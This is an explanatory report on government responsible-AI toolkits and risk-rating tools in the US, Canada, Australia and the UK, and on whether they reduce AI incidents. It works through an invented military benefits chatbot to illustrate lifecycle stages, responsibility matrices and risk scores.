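# Government responsible-AI toolkits and checklists: what they require and whether they reduce incidents

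## What government AI toolkits are and what it would mean for them to work

A responsible-AI toolkit is a set of questions, templates and software tools meant to help a team find and reduce the risks of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Governments have published these toolkits since about 2019, mainly for their own staff and contractors, who build, buy or run AI for jobs such as reviewing benefit claims, screening applicants for public posts or picking out objects in drone footage. Some are optional and others are compulsory. The practical question is whether teams that use them have fewer incidents, meaning events in which an AI system harms someone, than they would have had otherwise.

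The tools are widespread. *A Matrix for Selecting Responsible AI Frameworks* (Narayanan and Schoeberl, 2023), from a Georgetown University think tank, sorts about 40 free frameworks from companies, governments, international organizations and non-profits, and the United States, Canada and Australia have all issued more since. It is much harder to say whether the tools have reduced incidents. The US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) summarizes its toolkit in *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat explains Canada's compulsory questionnaire in *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Neither document gives figures on incidents with and without the tool. The missing figures are not evidence for or against the tools. An untested tool may work well, but a good study that found no effect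 would be real evidence of failure.

### Toolkits, checklists, assessments and incidents

The word "toolkit" can refer to many things. The Defense Department's toolkit combines questions for each stage of a system's life with a list of more than 70 tools, most of them standard open-source software. For example, a team building a chatbot to answer soldiers' questions about pay could go through the toolkit's questions for its current stage, find that it had not tested for errors across different groups of users, and choose a testing tool from the list.

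A checklist is simpler. It is a list of items that someone ticks off, such as "we have tested the system on data from the people it will serve". The tick records that someone considers the item done, but not how good the test was.

In a scored impact assessment, the answers carry points, and the total places the system in a risk band. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment has 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards, and it sorts systems into four levels, from little or no impact to very high impact. One completed example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for an employment insurance project, covers a machine-learning model meant to let officers focus more on critical tasks. Staff spot-check a random selection of claims where no change in benefit is expected. Australia's tool has officials rate each kind of risk before they add new safeguards (inherent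 risk) and again afterwards (residual risk).

A responsibility matrix is a table that assigns each task to named roles. The Defense toolkit uses the RASCI form, short for responsible, accountable, supporting, consulted and informed. When the pay chatbot is tested, a developer might be responsible for running the test and the program manager accountable for the result, with a data specialist supporting, a lawyer consulted and the help desk informed.

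An AI incident is an event in which the use or failure of an AI system caused harm, or nearly did. For example, a benefits system might wrongly stop a family's payments. Official definitions vary. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* to the national policy on government AI covers events in which an agency's AI "directly or indirectly leads to" injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights or legal obligations, or harm to property, communities or the environment. That definition excludes near misses unless an agency chooses to add them.

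### Voluntary and mandatory tools, 2019 to 2026

Canada made its assessment compulsory through a directive that took effect in April 2019. Agencies that have since put systems through the process include the federal police and the departments for employment, transport and veterans, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024). According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, about 97 federal institutions must comply for any system developed or bought after 1 April 2020 that makes or supports a decision affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The rule applies even when an officer has the final say. It covers a tool that filters résumés but not an email spam filter. The Canada Revenue Agency and the armed forces are outside the directive.

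The US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020 and followed them in 2022 with a plan of 64 lines of effort, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The toolkit came out of that plan in November 2023. The launch notice, CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023), described it as a "voluntary process". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework the same year for organizations of any kind. That framework is also voluntary, and it is under revision, according to a notice in NIST's *Measure*, part of the accompanying playbook.

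US civilian agencies have also faced binding requirements, but for years these dealt more with inventories and planning than with assessing individual systems. At the time of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), agencies had to list their AI uses, but the White House budget office had not yet written government-wide guidance on acquiring and using AI. By May 2024, the office had provided most of what the law required.

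Australia moved from a trial to a mandate in about a year. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which advises the government on technology, tested a draft assessment with 21 volunteer agencies between September and November 2024, according to its *About the AI impact assessment tool*. A revised policy took effect on 15 December 2025. It binds most central government bodies but exempts the intelligence agencies, according to the DTA's *Implementation* (2025). The core duty, set out in the DTA's *AI use case impact assessment*, is that agencies must finish an assessment and apply the safeguards they have agreed on before they deploy any AI use that meets the policy's criteria. The DTA's deadline for putting that requirement into practice is 15 December 2026, and agencies have until 30 April 2027 to deal with older uses they have not yet assessed.

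Meanwhile, the Pentagon changed its emphasis in a January 2026 strategy memorandum, which put speed first and, by GAO's account, clarified that responsible AI means using models free of usage restrictions that could limit lawful military applications. CDAO still describes its toolkit as a "Minimum Viable Product", the software industry's term for a first usable version, but one CDAO web page now expands the "RAI" in the toolkit's name as "Reliable" AI. Anyone comparing the military's results over time would have to account for the fact that RAI does not mean quite the same thing in 2026 as it did in 2020.

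Whether a toolkit is voluntary or mandatory also affects how well researchers can measure its effect on incidents. Teams that choose an optional toolkit are probably already more careful than average, so a low incident rate among them may owe little to the toolkit. A mandate removes much of that problem, but once every agency has to comply, there may be no similar group to compare them with. A mandate also brings in teams that only want to get the form finished.

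### Four links between a form and fewer incidents

An AI toolkit reduces incidents only if teams use it, the ratings they produce are accurate, those ratings change the system or the decision to deploy it, and that change prevents harm that would otherwise have occurred. A team can therefore comply with a toolkit by completing the assessment it requires, without preventing any incidents.

Whether teams use a tool is the easiest thing to check. Auditors can ask for the paperwork, compare its date with the deployment date, and survey the staff involved. Checking is worthwhile even where a policy has been in place for years. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reported that when GAO surveyed ten Defense Department components about one AI project each, four respondents said that no requirements for the project matched the department's responsible-AI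 tenets. Management software can also help. CSIAC's *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI and the RAI Toolkit* (2024), a briefing hosted by a Defense Department information center, includes executive dashboards that show compliance, status and risk across an organization. Such a dashboard can show that a team skipped its assessment, but not whether a completed assessment was done badly.

Accuracy is harder to establish, partly because the people answering the questions often work on the project and may be optimistic or may not know the answers. Canada's guidance tells them to choose the lowest-scoring option when an answer is unknown. That is cautious for questions about safeguards, since a team gets no credit for protections it cannot confirm, but for questions about risk it can lower the rating. iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"* reports that New South Wales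 replaced what its AI office called "lengthy, subjective self-assessments", so officials there evidently had doubts about this kind of exercise too.

Researchers can test the accuracy of ratings by having several teams rate the same system. If one team rates it "low" and another rates it "high", at least one of them is wrong. Teams can also agree and still be wrong if they all miss the same problem, so a better test compares ratings with what later happens to the systems. That test takes years and requires a good record of failures.

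Whether a rating leads to an actual change depends heavily on what the rating triggers. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a human must make the final decision when a system is rated at either of the two highest levels. A system at the top level also needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, before it can operate. In Australia, an agency must put a project with a high inherent rating under a board or senior executive and review it at least once a year after deployment. Advice in a voluntary toolkit carries no such requirement, although a manager can still act on it.

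Case studies and document comparisons are the natural way to examine this link. Canadian departments are supposed to complete the assessment twice, at the start of design and again before launch, so a researcher with both versions could see what changed and ask the team why. But departments publish the final version, and a project that managers abandon at the design stage may never have one. The public collection of assessments could therefore leave out the cases where the process did the most good.

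Even a sensible safeguard can fail at the last link, from change to prevented harm. For example, a department may add a human reviewer, as the rules require, but the reviewer may approve nearly everything the system recommends. To find out whether safeguards work, researchers need to compare incidents in similar systems with and without them. Random assignment would be the most convincing design, but a staggered rollout, with some agencies starting earlier than others, is more realistic. Simply comparing heavily and lightly assessed systems could be badly misleading, because governments reserve their toughest requirements for the riskiest systems, which would probably have more incidents anyway. All of these designs also need reliable incident counts, which are hard to get. NIST recommends that organizations document errors and incidents and regularly assess whether their controls are effective.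 If they did so consistently, this research would be far more feasible.

Because the links come in sequence, modest weaknesses compound quickly. If, for illustration, each link holds 70% of the time when the ones before it have held, the chance that all four hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. The tool would then prevent roughly a quarter of the incidents it could in principle have prevented.

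Comparing incident rates directly would test the whole chain at once, but it requires many systems. The Defense Department reported 378 AI uses as of February 2026. Suppose one in a hundred has a serious incident each year and a tool halves that rate. If the department applied the tool to 189 of its systems and not to the other 189, it should expect about one incident a year in the first group and two in the second, a difference that chance could easily produce or erase. Finding no difference would therefore be very weak evidence about the tool's effect, which is one reason to test the links separately as well.

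### What supporters want from the tools

Supporters also defend toolkits on grounds other than incident counts, and some hardly mention incidents. CDAO says the toolkit lets people build "traceability and assurance concepts" into development. Traceability means that someone can later reconstruct which risks a team identified, what it did about them, and which principle each step served. CDAO also says the responsibility matrix helps program managers, who do not need to know everything about a project or track down the right expert for each answer. Australia's policy has a similar aim. It requires every AI use within its scope to have an accountable owner and an entry in an internal register (Digital Transformation Agency, 2026).

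Toolkits are also meant to build confidence, which may be their main selling point in the military. *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* (Johnson and Hanna, 2024), written by the toolkit's chief architect and a naval intelligence officer, sums up the toolkit's value in one word, "assurance". The argument is that commanders and troops hesitate to use systems they do not trust, so careful assessment gets useful AI into service sooner. Responding to critics who expect the opposite, CDAO insists that responsible AI is "not an impediment to warfighter effectiveness". Civilian governments make a similar argument. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* describes its purpose as enabling "accelerated and sustainable adoption", and New South Wales promised that its reform would cut some evaluations from days to less than half an hour.

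Canada's stated aims relate more directly to incidents. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat lists reducing risks to clients, institutions and society as an objective of the directive, along with more efficient, accurate and consistent decisions. It expects departments to reduce negative outcomes when they encounter them. It also wants the public to have information about automated systems and people to be able to challenge decisions. Someone refused a benefit is better off with an explanation and a way to appeal, even if the system makes as many mistakes as before.

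For the same reason, a tool can achieve most of what its supporters want without reducing incidents. A good record helps investigators work out why a system failed, but only after the failure. An accountable owner may lack the expertise to spot a flaw or the authority to delay a launch. How much confidence a system deserves depends on how well it was tested, and a reassuring assessment of a faulty system could lead people to rely on it too much.

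Growing use of AI can also raise total incidents even if a toolkit reduces the number per system. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), US federal agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024. If a toolkit cut incidents per system by 20% while the number of systems doubled, total incidents would rise by 60% (0.8 × 2 = 1.6). An agency could still truthfully report that its AI had become safer per system.

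## What a lifecycle toolkit asks developers to do and who must answer for it

The US Defense Department's toolkit follows the AI lifecycle, from the first idea for a system to its retirement. In December 2024 CDAO released an edition for generative AI, which produces content such as text or images. This edition has seven stages: intake, ideation, assessment, development or acquisition, testing, integration and deployment, and use. According to CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), it helps teams apply an earlier department memorandum on the risks of generative AI. It shares its structure and much of its content with the general toolkit of 2023, but CDAO added new questions and 33 more tools. Much of the general toolkit came from other sources, and CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary* lists among them the NIST framework, an engineering standard on ethical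 concerns in system design, and worksheets from the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military.

To illustrate the stages, suppose a military benefits office wants a chatbot to answer questions from service members and their families about housing allowances, health cover and education grants. The chatbot will explain the rules but not decide claims. The office plans to buy a commercial language model and connect it to its own library of benefit rules. The project and its numbers are invented.

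### SHIELD and the statement of concern

The toolkit's questions belong to an assessment with the name SHIELD, whose letters stand for six activities. CDAO describes them roughly as follows:

- **Set foundations:** find the laws, policies and ethical principles that apply, and the harms and benefits the system might bring.
- **Hone operationalizations:** turn those broad aims into things the team can measure.
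- **Improve and innovate:** reduce the risks, and look for ways to do better than the minimum.
- **Evaluate progress:** test whether the system meets the aims.
- **Log for traceability:** check that the records are in order and share lessons with other projects.
- **Detect via continuous monitoring:** watch for declining performance once the system is in use.

The six activities follow the seven stages, with some exceptions. Honing, for instance, belongs to the assessment stage. It is probably the least familiar activity, and CDAO explains it using the example of a system that detects and tracks objects. One of the department's ethical principles is that AI should be "governable", which includes being able to detect unintended consequences. A team cannot test for that directly, but it can install software that estimates how reliable the system is in a particular case, for example by flagging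 images unlike those it was trained on.

The link between the activities is the statement of concern, a short factual description of a risk or an opportunity. The team writes its first statements early on and returns to them throughout the project. Each one has five parts. The benefits office might write this one:

| Part | Entry for the benefits chatbot |
|---|---|
| Concern | The chatbot gives a wrong eligibility rule or deadline, and a family misses money it was entitled to. |
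| Measurement | Benefits officers mark the chatbot's answers to 300 past enquiries. At most 2% may be seriously wrong overall, and at most 5% for any group of claimants. |
| Mitigation | The chatbot answers only from current rules, shows the rule and its date, and passes the enquiry to a person if it finds no matching rule. |
| Status | Open. The chatbot missed the target for reservists, so their enquiries go to a person for now. |
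| Update log | 3 March: concern recorded. 12 May: first test, 18 wrong answers. 9 June: second test, 5 wrong answers, 4 of them to reservists. |

How useful the statement is depends on how specific it is. If the office had written only that "the chatbot may be inaccurate", nobody could have said when the concern was resolved. The five parts encourage a team to be specific but can't guarantee it. A team can also write excellent statements and still miss the risk that later causes an incident. CDAO offers a companion guide for finding sources of risk and quantifying them.

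### The seven stages, from proposal to retirement

At **intake**, the team works out what it wants the system to do and which rules apply. This is also a sensible time to use the generative-AI edition's prescreening guide, which covers whether generative AI suits the need. In the benefits office, many enquiries only require arithmetic, such as working out the housing allowance for a sergeant with two children at a particular base. An ordinary online calculator gives the same correct answer every time, so the office decides to send those enquiries to a calculator and keep the chatbot for open-ended questions. This removes a whole class of errors before the office buys anything. The stage produces a list of applicable laws and policies and a first set of concerns.

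**Ideation** covers who will use the system, who else it will affect, and what could go wrong. One item, which comes up again during development, concerns how the design will reduce the "ethical/risk burden" that the system would otherwise place on its users, decision-makers and others it affects. For the benefits chatbot, the burden is mostly deciding whether to believe an answer. Showing the rule and its date makes that easier. A disclaimer telling people to check everything with the office would protect the office but put the burden back on the family. By the end of the stage, the team should have a fuller set of statements of concern.

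During **assessment**, the team decides how to judge whether the system is good enough. CDAO asks whether every requirement, statement of concern and mitigation has "benchmarks of success and failure", and how the team will establish its performance metrics. The answers fill in the measurement part of each statement of concern, and together amount to a test plan.

The team mostly has to choose the benchmarks itself, though CDAO has said that future versions will offer more guidance on suitable benchmarks for common models and uses. The toolkit doesn't establish that 2% is the right limit for wrong answers about benefits. A sensible starting point would be the rate at which the office's telephone staff give seriously wrong answers now. If that rate is 4%, a chatbot at 2% would be an improvement, but if it is 0.5%, the same chatbot would be worse than the staff.

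The questions for **development or acquisition** are especially detailed about contracts. CDAO's *RAI Toolkit*, the web version of the general edition, includes these:

- Do the requirements avoid locking the department into one vendor, and do they cover access for auditing the model?
- If something goes wrong with a bought system, have the supplier and the organization agreed who is responsible and who is accountable?
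- Have the team and the vendor budgeted for responsible-AI work?

The supplier question matters to the benefits office because the vendor could change the underlying model at any time, and the chatbot might then give different answers even though nobody in the office had touched it. A good contract would require the vendor to announce changes in advance and keep the old version running until the office has tested the new one. It would also specify who pays for the test. These terms are much harder to negotiate after the contract is signed.

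The budget question lists eleven items, including continuous monitoring, retraining the model, training users, routine audits and shutting the system down at the end of its life. Another item is uploading lessons to "use case and incident repositories", which would help fill the gap in incident data if teams did it. The budget question is one of the more practical parts of the toolkit, because a team that promises weekly monitoring but has no budget for it will probably stop once the developers move to another project.

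The main documents from this stage are data, model and system cards, which briefly describe each component and how people should use it. CDAO also asks for plans to document where the data came from, who collected and labelled it, and how it was changed. The last document is a traceability matrix, a table that links each version of the model to its test results. The benefits office would need the matrix to investigate a complaint about an answer from an earlier version.

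At this stage, CDAO asks whether the team has measured users' "justified confidence" in the system, whether the level is acceptable, and whether it can be increased. The word "justified" suggests that confidence should match how good the system is, but CDAO does not directly ask whether users trust it too much. For the benefits chatbot, too much trust may well be the bigger danger, since a fluent answer that cites a rule looks authoritative even when the rule is the wrong one. CDAO partly covers this by asking how the team will check that people understand the system's measures of its own uncertainty.

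In the first round of **testing**, the chatbot gets 18 of 300 answers seriously wrong, or 6%. The team finds outdated pages in the rule library and removes them. The second round produces 5 such errors, or 1.7%, which meets the overall target of 2%. But four of the five are among the 40 questions from reservists, whose entitlements depend on what kind of duty they are on. That is an error rate of 10%, twice the limit the team had set for any one group, so the chatbot fails.

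Even the overall error rate is uncertain. With 5 errors in 300 answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to nearly 4%. A larger test would narrow the range, but benefits officers would have to mark more answers. The record from this stage contains the test results and a new status for each statement of concern.

At **integration and deployment**, the team connects the system to real users and checks that its records are complete. Most military software also needs an authorization to operate, a security approval for running it on a government network. CDAO says the toolkit's documents can help a project through that review and let it "quickly demonstrate" due diligence if it is later scrutinized. This helps careful teams, but it also gives every team a reason to write documents that will look good to a reviewer, which may discourage frank descriptions of weaknesses.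 For the chatbot, one of the most useful checks is confirming that the live system uses the same rule library the team tested.

The last stage, **use**, continues until the office retires the chatbot. The team watches for declining performance and for new technology that could improve the system. Performance can decline even if the chatbot stays the same. For example, if allowance rates rise in January and nobody updates the rule library, answers that were right in December become wrong. The office therefore samples answers each week, reads complaints and adds what it finds to the update log.

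Even with reservists' questions going to a person, the second test still leaves one seriously wrong answer in 260. At that rate, if the chatbot handles 2,000 enquiries a week, it would give about eight such answers. Whether those become incidents depends largely on how many people notice in time.

### How binding a gate is

A team should address every question labelled [GATE] before it moves to the next stage. The benefits chatbot's reservist result would be an obvious reason to stop before deployment, but the team could reasonably continue without a complete fix by sending reservists' enquiries to a person.

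The gates are only advisory, however. CDAO says that moving on with a gate unaddressed is "not recommended", and the toolkit has no legal or policy authority of its own. Projects may also need to set the thresholds for their gates themselves, on the grounds that they know their field best. That is often true. Benefits officers, for example, know much better than CDAO which mistakes cost a family money. But the people who set the threshold may also want to launch, and a team that missed a 5% limit could decide that 10% had been reasonable all along. Projects can guard against this by fixing the number before testing and having someone outside the project approve any change to it.

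The toolkit can have more force when it helps teams comply with a binding rule. For example, the department's directive on autonomous weapons requires projects to show that they have plans for following the AI ethical principles, and CDAO says teams could use the toolkit to do so. A team building a benefits chatbot would not have this obligation.

### Who does the work and who answers for it

CDAO attaches a RASCI matrix to each item in the toolkit. The matrix's most important distinction is between the responsible person, who does the task, and the accountable person, who answers for the result and has the authority to accept or reject it. The list of roles covers everyone from data engineers to senior leaders, and CDAO adapted it from the department's cyber workforce framework.

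The tags refer to kinds of job, so each project still has to decide which person fills each role. A five-row matrix for the benefits chatbot might look like this:

| Task | Responsible | Accountable | Supporting | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the benefit rules current | Policy officer | Head of benefits | Data engineer | Lawyer | Help desk |
| Test answers before launch and after each model change | Test specialist | Program manager | Benefits officers | Supplier | Head of benefits |
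| Review a sample of answers each week | Help-desk lead | Program manager | Data analyst | Privacy officer | Supplier |
| Return to the previous version | Supplier's engineer | Program manager | Network staff | Test specialist | Help desk |
| Switch the chatbot off | Network duty officer | *Nobody named* | Supplier's engineer | Head of benefits | Help desk |

The last row shows that nobody has the job of deciding when to switch off the chatbot, a kind of gap that a matrix is good at exposing. If the chatbot started giving every family the wrong deadline on a Saturday, the duty officer would know how to switch it off but not who could authorize it. The officer could act alone and risk blame for closing a public service, or could spend the weekend trying to reach someone senior. Without the table, the team might easily have assumed that the program manager was responsible for the decision.

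The toolkit's responsibility-flows questionnaire addresses the same problem but is organized around events. The team must name who monitors the system, who returns it to an earlier version and who switches it off. CDAO said the planned tool would also make clear who is accountable for setting the gates and for letting a project through them. For the chatbot, these questions would probably have exposed the gap faster than the matrix did, because they start with what happens in an emergency. The matrix better covers routine work, such as keeping the rules current, which is where most of the chatbot's errors would come from.

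Neither method works as well in a small team. CDAO recognizes that one person may hold several roles and that some teams have only one member. If the same developer runs the test and is accountable for the result, every cell in the matrix is filled, but nobody else checks the work. A full table may also name someone who can't do the job well. For example, the program manager is accountable for three of the five tasks above, and the table does not show whether that person has time for them.

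Other governments use shorter lists of roles. New South Wales's 2022 AI Assurance Framework required projects to identify the officers responsible for the use of the system's insights and decisions, the project's outcomes, its technical performance, and the governance of its data. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template that public bodies use to publish details of their algorithms, has a field for a single senior responsible owner. This makes it easy to find out who answers for a system, but it would not have revealed that nobody could order the chatbot's shutdown on a Saturday. The four New South Wales roles separate the person who answers for the technology from the person who answers for how staff use it, which is sensible because a chatbot can work exactly as its developers intended and still mislead people when an office uses it for the wrong job. The Defense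 matrix is the most detailed of the three but takes the most work to maintain, since any staff change can make an entry out of date.

### What a team may leave out

CDAO designed the toolkit so that very little in it is compulsory. A team can start at any stage, filter the questions by role or topic, or take one item from the tools list and ignore the rest. A LITE version contains only the most critical elements, including the recommended gates. *Operationalizing AI Assurance*, a September 2025 slide deck by Johnson, the department's chief of responsible AI, also shows a "Rapid Deployment" version that displays only the most essential questions. A low-risk project could reasonably skip much of the full assessment.

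There is a good case for this. The same toolkit has to serve a benefits chatbot and a system that picks out targets, and many questions that are vital for one are pointless for the other. People who have to answer pointless questions tend to stop reading carefully and may rush through the ones that matter. Johnson also says the department has to work with a shortage of people trained in AI assurance and with immature testing methods. If specialists are scarce, it makes sense to spend their time on the riskiest systems. Because the toolkit is voluntary, teams might not use a version that took weeks to complete.

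The objection is that a team has to decide which questions are relevant before it has done the analysis that would show which ones are. The benefits office might well call its chatbot low-risk because it answers questions but doesn't decide claims. The office could then skip the items on whether the system works equally well for different groups, and launch without discovering the problem with reservists. The people choosing what to skip usually also have a deadline, which gives them a reason to see a question as irrelevant.

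CDAO filters the items by role so that team members see only the ones they need. But if a question belongs to test specialists and the project has none, it may not appear in anyone's filtered list, so someone has to read the unfiltered version at least once.

CDAO praises tailoring at length in its guidance, yet it also says that even small teams should "thoroughly delve into all the steps and roles". Those instructions are hard to reconcile unless "delve into" means reading every item and answering only the relevant ones. That would be a reasonable compromise, particularly if the team also wrote a sentence explaining each omission. The benefits office would then have had to write down why differences between groups did not matter for its chatbot, and a reviewer who knew anything about reservists' benefits could have objected. Written reasons would also help researchers distinguish items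 the team considered and rejected from items it never saw.

### The toolkit after the January 2026 strategy

CDAO still offers the toolkit, but the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, has changed its priorities. In its strategy memorandum of 9 January, the department told staff to treat moving too slowly as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). The memorandum lists testing, certification and authorizations to operate among the areas where the department must remove "blockers". It creates a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and it orders CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with it.

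The memorandum does not mention the toolkit. Because the toolkit is voluntary, the board has nothing to waive, and a team may use it in December 2026 as it could in 2025. The indirect effects could be larger, because the toolkit's documents help a project through later reviews, and teams would have less reason to complete it if those reviews became lighter or disappeared. The requirement on autonomous weapons comes from a department directive, not a statute, so the board could apparently waive that too.

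Incentives have shifted too. The memorandum directs CDAO to measure how quickly its flagship projects deploy AI, how much people use the systems and how the systems affect missions, but not to count incidents directly. Future funding is to depend mainly on use and mission effect. If a program manager delays a launch for a month to fix a problem, the project will look slower, and the official figures will not show the harm that the delay prevented.

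The memorandum also calls for deploying the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. For the benefits chatbot, that is demanding but possible. If marking an answer takes five minutes, the 300-question test takes 25 hours of staff time, which a few officers could manage in a week. A system that needs field trials would have much more trouble meeting the deadline. Speed also matters more on the battlefield, where falling behind an adversary's technology could lead to deaths, than in a benefits office with a working telephone line, which loses little by waiting another month.

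*Governance as a "Blocker"*, a commentary on the memorandum, argues that the memorandum turns governance from a baseline into a "negotiable exception" and departs from the department's earlier practice of seeking assurance throughout the lifecycle. The commentary also criticizes a new requirement that AI contracts permit "any lawful use", which it says moves responsibility for managing risk from suppliers to the government. This affects the toolkit's question about who answers when a bought system fails. If a supplier cannot restrict how the department uses its model, it can argue strongly that it should not be accountable for the consequences. The benefits office would then need to name one of its own officials in more of the accountable cells.

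CDAO has also been changing the toolkit's name. In February 2026, it called it the Responsible AI Toolkit and described it as helping teams address "potential risks and ethical considerations". By August, CDAO was calling it the AI Assurance Toolkit on a nearly identical page that mentioned potential risks but no longer ethical considerations. Both descriptions still referred to the department's AI ethical principles. CDAO gives no reason for the new name, and the January memorandum may not explain it, since Johnson was already describing the work as "AI assurance" in 2025. The old name was still in use in September 2026, when CDAO's *Responsible AI* page directed visitors to the general and generative-AI toolkits.

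CDAO's *Resources* list shows no version of the toolkit newer than the generative-AI one from December 2024. But the newest item of any kind on the list dates from January 2025, so CDAO may have revised the toolkit without updating the list. CDAO may also lack the staff for a major revision. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the responsible-AI office had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February.

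Responsibility for using the toolkit falls mostly on the military services and defense agencies, which GAO says must carry out the responsible-AI guidance and policy that CDAO provides. A joint forum is supposed to settle shared problems, and in October 2026 GAO recommended that CDAO define the forum's roles and responsibilities and how often it meets. Until that happens, a project team with a question the toolkit doesn't answer may have trouble finding out who should decide.

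## How the tools turn answers into risk ratings

A rating turns a written description of a risk into a number or a label, so that an official who has never seen the system can compare its risks and decide how much scrutiny it needs. Most of the tools start with estimates of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Officials then use a risk matrix, a grid that gives one score for each combination of likelihood and consequence levels. Canada's questionnaire instead gives points for answers about the project and adds them up.

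The benefits chatbot can serve as a test case for three of the four tools. Its figures are again invented.

### Defense: totals in six categories

The Department of Defense's toolkit has a companion for rating risk, the *Defense AI Guide on Risk* (DAGR), which is also voluntary. DAGR sorts risks into six categories: social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability. These cover much more than harm to the public. Economic risks include trouble getting funding, political risks include changes in legislation, and operational risks include legal and ethical problems. A high score may therefore reflect a threat to the project rather than a likely AI incident.

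For each risk, the assessors choose one of four likelihood bands: very unlikely (up to about 20%), unlikely (21% to 50%), likely (51% to 80%) or very likely (above 80%). They also decide what minor, modest, major and extreme consequences would mean for their project, then choose one of those four levels. In the guide's example, a likely event with extreme consequences scores 12. The team then accepts, transfers, mitigates or avoids the risk and scores it again to get the residual risk. In the example, a mitigation makes the event very unlikely but leaves the consequences extreme, so the score falls to 4.

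Both scores fit a simple formula, in which each scale runs from 1 to 4:

- **Score** = likelihood × consequence
- **Before mitigation:** 3 × 4 = 12
- **After mitigation:** 1 × 4 = 4

The team then adds up the scores within each category. For example, three technological risks with scores of 1, 3 and 3 give a total of 7. Every extra risk the team identifies adds to the total, so a thorough team can end up with a worse score than a careless one.

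DAGR lets the decision maker set the acceptable level of risk, but it offers a sample rule. Every risk must score below 6, every category total must be below 30, and there must be "zero risk of human and environmental harm". If the grid multiplies the likelihood and consequence levels, a risk with an extreme consequence passes only when it is very unlikely, because an unlikely one scores 8. A risk with a minor consequence would pass even if it were almost certain. The highest passing score would be 4, so a category could contain at most seven risks with that score, since eight would total 32. The zero-risk condition is far harder to meet. Read literally, it would rule out any weapon, and also a chatbot that might cause a family to lose its housing allowance.

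DAGR also adds risk to a system's totals when it depends on another system. Suppose the chatbot relies on a separate search system to find the right benefit rule. The team estimates the strength of the dependency as a percentage, multiplies each of the search system's residual category totals by it, and adds the results to the chatbot's totals. In the guide's example, one system has a social total of 7 and another depends on it at 30%, so the dependent system's social total rises by 7 × 0.30 = 2.1.

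If each system depends on the other, the team does the calculation in both directions. The guide's example gives the first system 30% influence over the second, and the second 70% influence over the first. Suppose their social totals are 7 and 10:

- **First system:** 7 + (0.70 × 10) = 14
- **Second system:** 10 + (0.30 × 7) = 12.1

The system that looked safer on its own now has the higher score because it relies heavily on the riskier one. This is a sensible result that a team would miss if it assessed each system separately. The weak point is the percentage, which DAGR explains how to use but not how to estimate. Doubling the percentage doubles the adjustment, so a total of 12.1 looks more precise than the judgements behind it.

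Missing a threshold does not stop a project. The Department of Defense says the decision to field the system should then be "escalated appropriately", and that DAGR's questions are not go/no-go criteria.

### The UK: likelihood times impact

The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), which came out on 8 September, uses a finer scale. Teams score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply them, so a risk can score anything from 1 to 25. They look for risks under nine headings:

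- financial
- legal and regulatory compliance
- transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress
- technical robustness
- security
- people and the environment

The probability bands differ from DAGR's, mostly at the low end:

| Chance of the event | DAGR | UK toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Very unlikely (1) | Rare (1) |
| 15% | Very unlikely (1) | Unlikely (2) |
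| 40% | Unlikely (2) | Possible (3) |
| 70% | Likely (3) | Likely (4) |
| 90% | Very likely (4) | Almost certain (5) |

The UK scale is better suited to serious harms, for which the difference between 3% and 15% matters a great deal.

Neither scale gives a period for its percentages, and for a busy system the period can matter more than anything else in the calculation. When reservists' questions went to a person, the benefits chatbot gave one seriously wrong answer in 260. The chance that its next answer will be seriously wrong is about 0.4%, which scores 1 on the UK scale. But the chance of at least one such answer in a week of 2,000 enquiries is above 99%, which scores 5. If the impact is 3, the chatbot's risk score is either 3 or 15, and both scores are consistent with the UK likelihood table. A team can largely avoid the problem by choosing a period, such as a year of normal use, and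 applying it to every risk.

The UK guidance says there is "a lack of historical data" for estimating how likely AI risks are. It tells teams to combine several methods: studying past outages and user errors in the service, measuring the model's accuracy and bias, asking experts, and running trials with users. A test gives a reasonable estimate of how likely wrong answers about benefits are, but the team will mostly have to rely on expert opinion for the likelihood of a successful legal challenge or a leak of personal data. A likelihood of 3 could then be a measured rate for one risk and a guess for another, and a manager can't tell which from the number alone.

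Impact can also be hard to reduce to one number because a risk may turn out in several ways. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* lets the team either use the worst outcome or weight the outcomes and combine them. Suppose a wrong deadline has a likelihood of 4. In three cases out of four, the family is only inconvenienced, an impact of 2, but in the fourth it loses a grant, an impact of 4.

- **Worst outcome:** 4 × 4 = 16
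- **Weighted outcomes:** 4 × (0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 4) = 4 × 2.5 = 10

The weighted figure is closer to the average harm, while the worst-outcome figure is more cautious. Either could be reasonable, but if a department lets each team choose, it can't safely compare the teams' scores.

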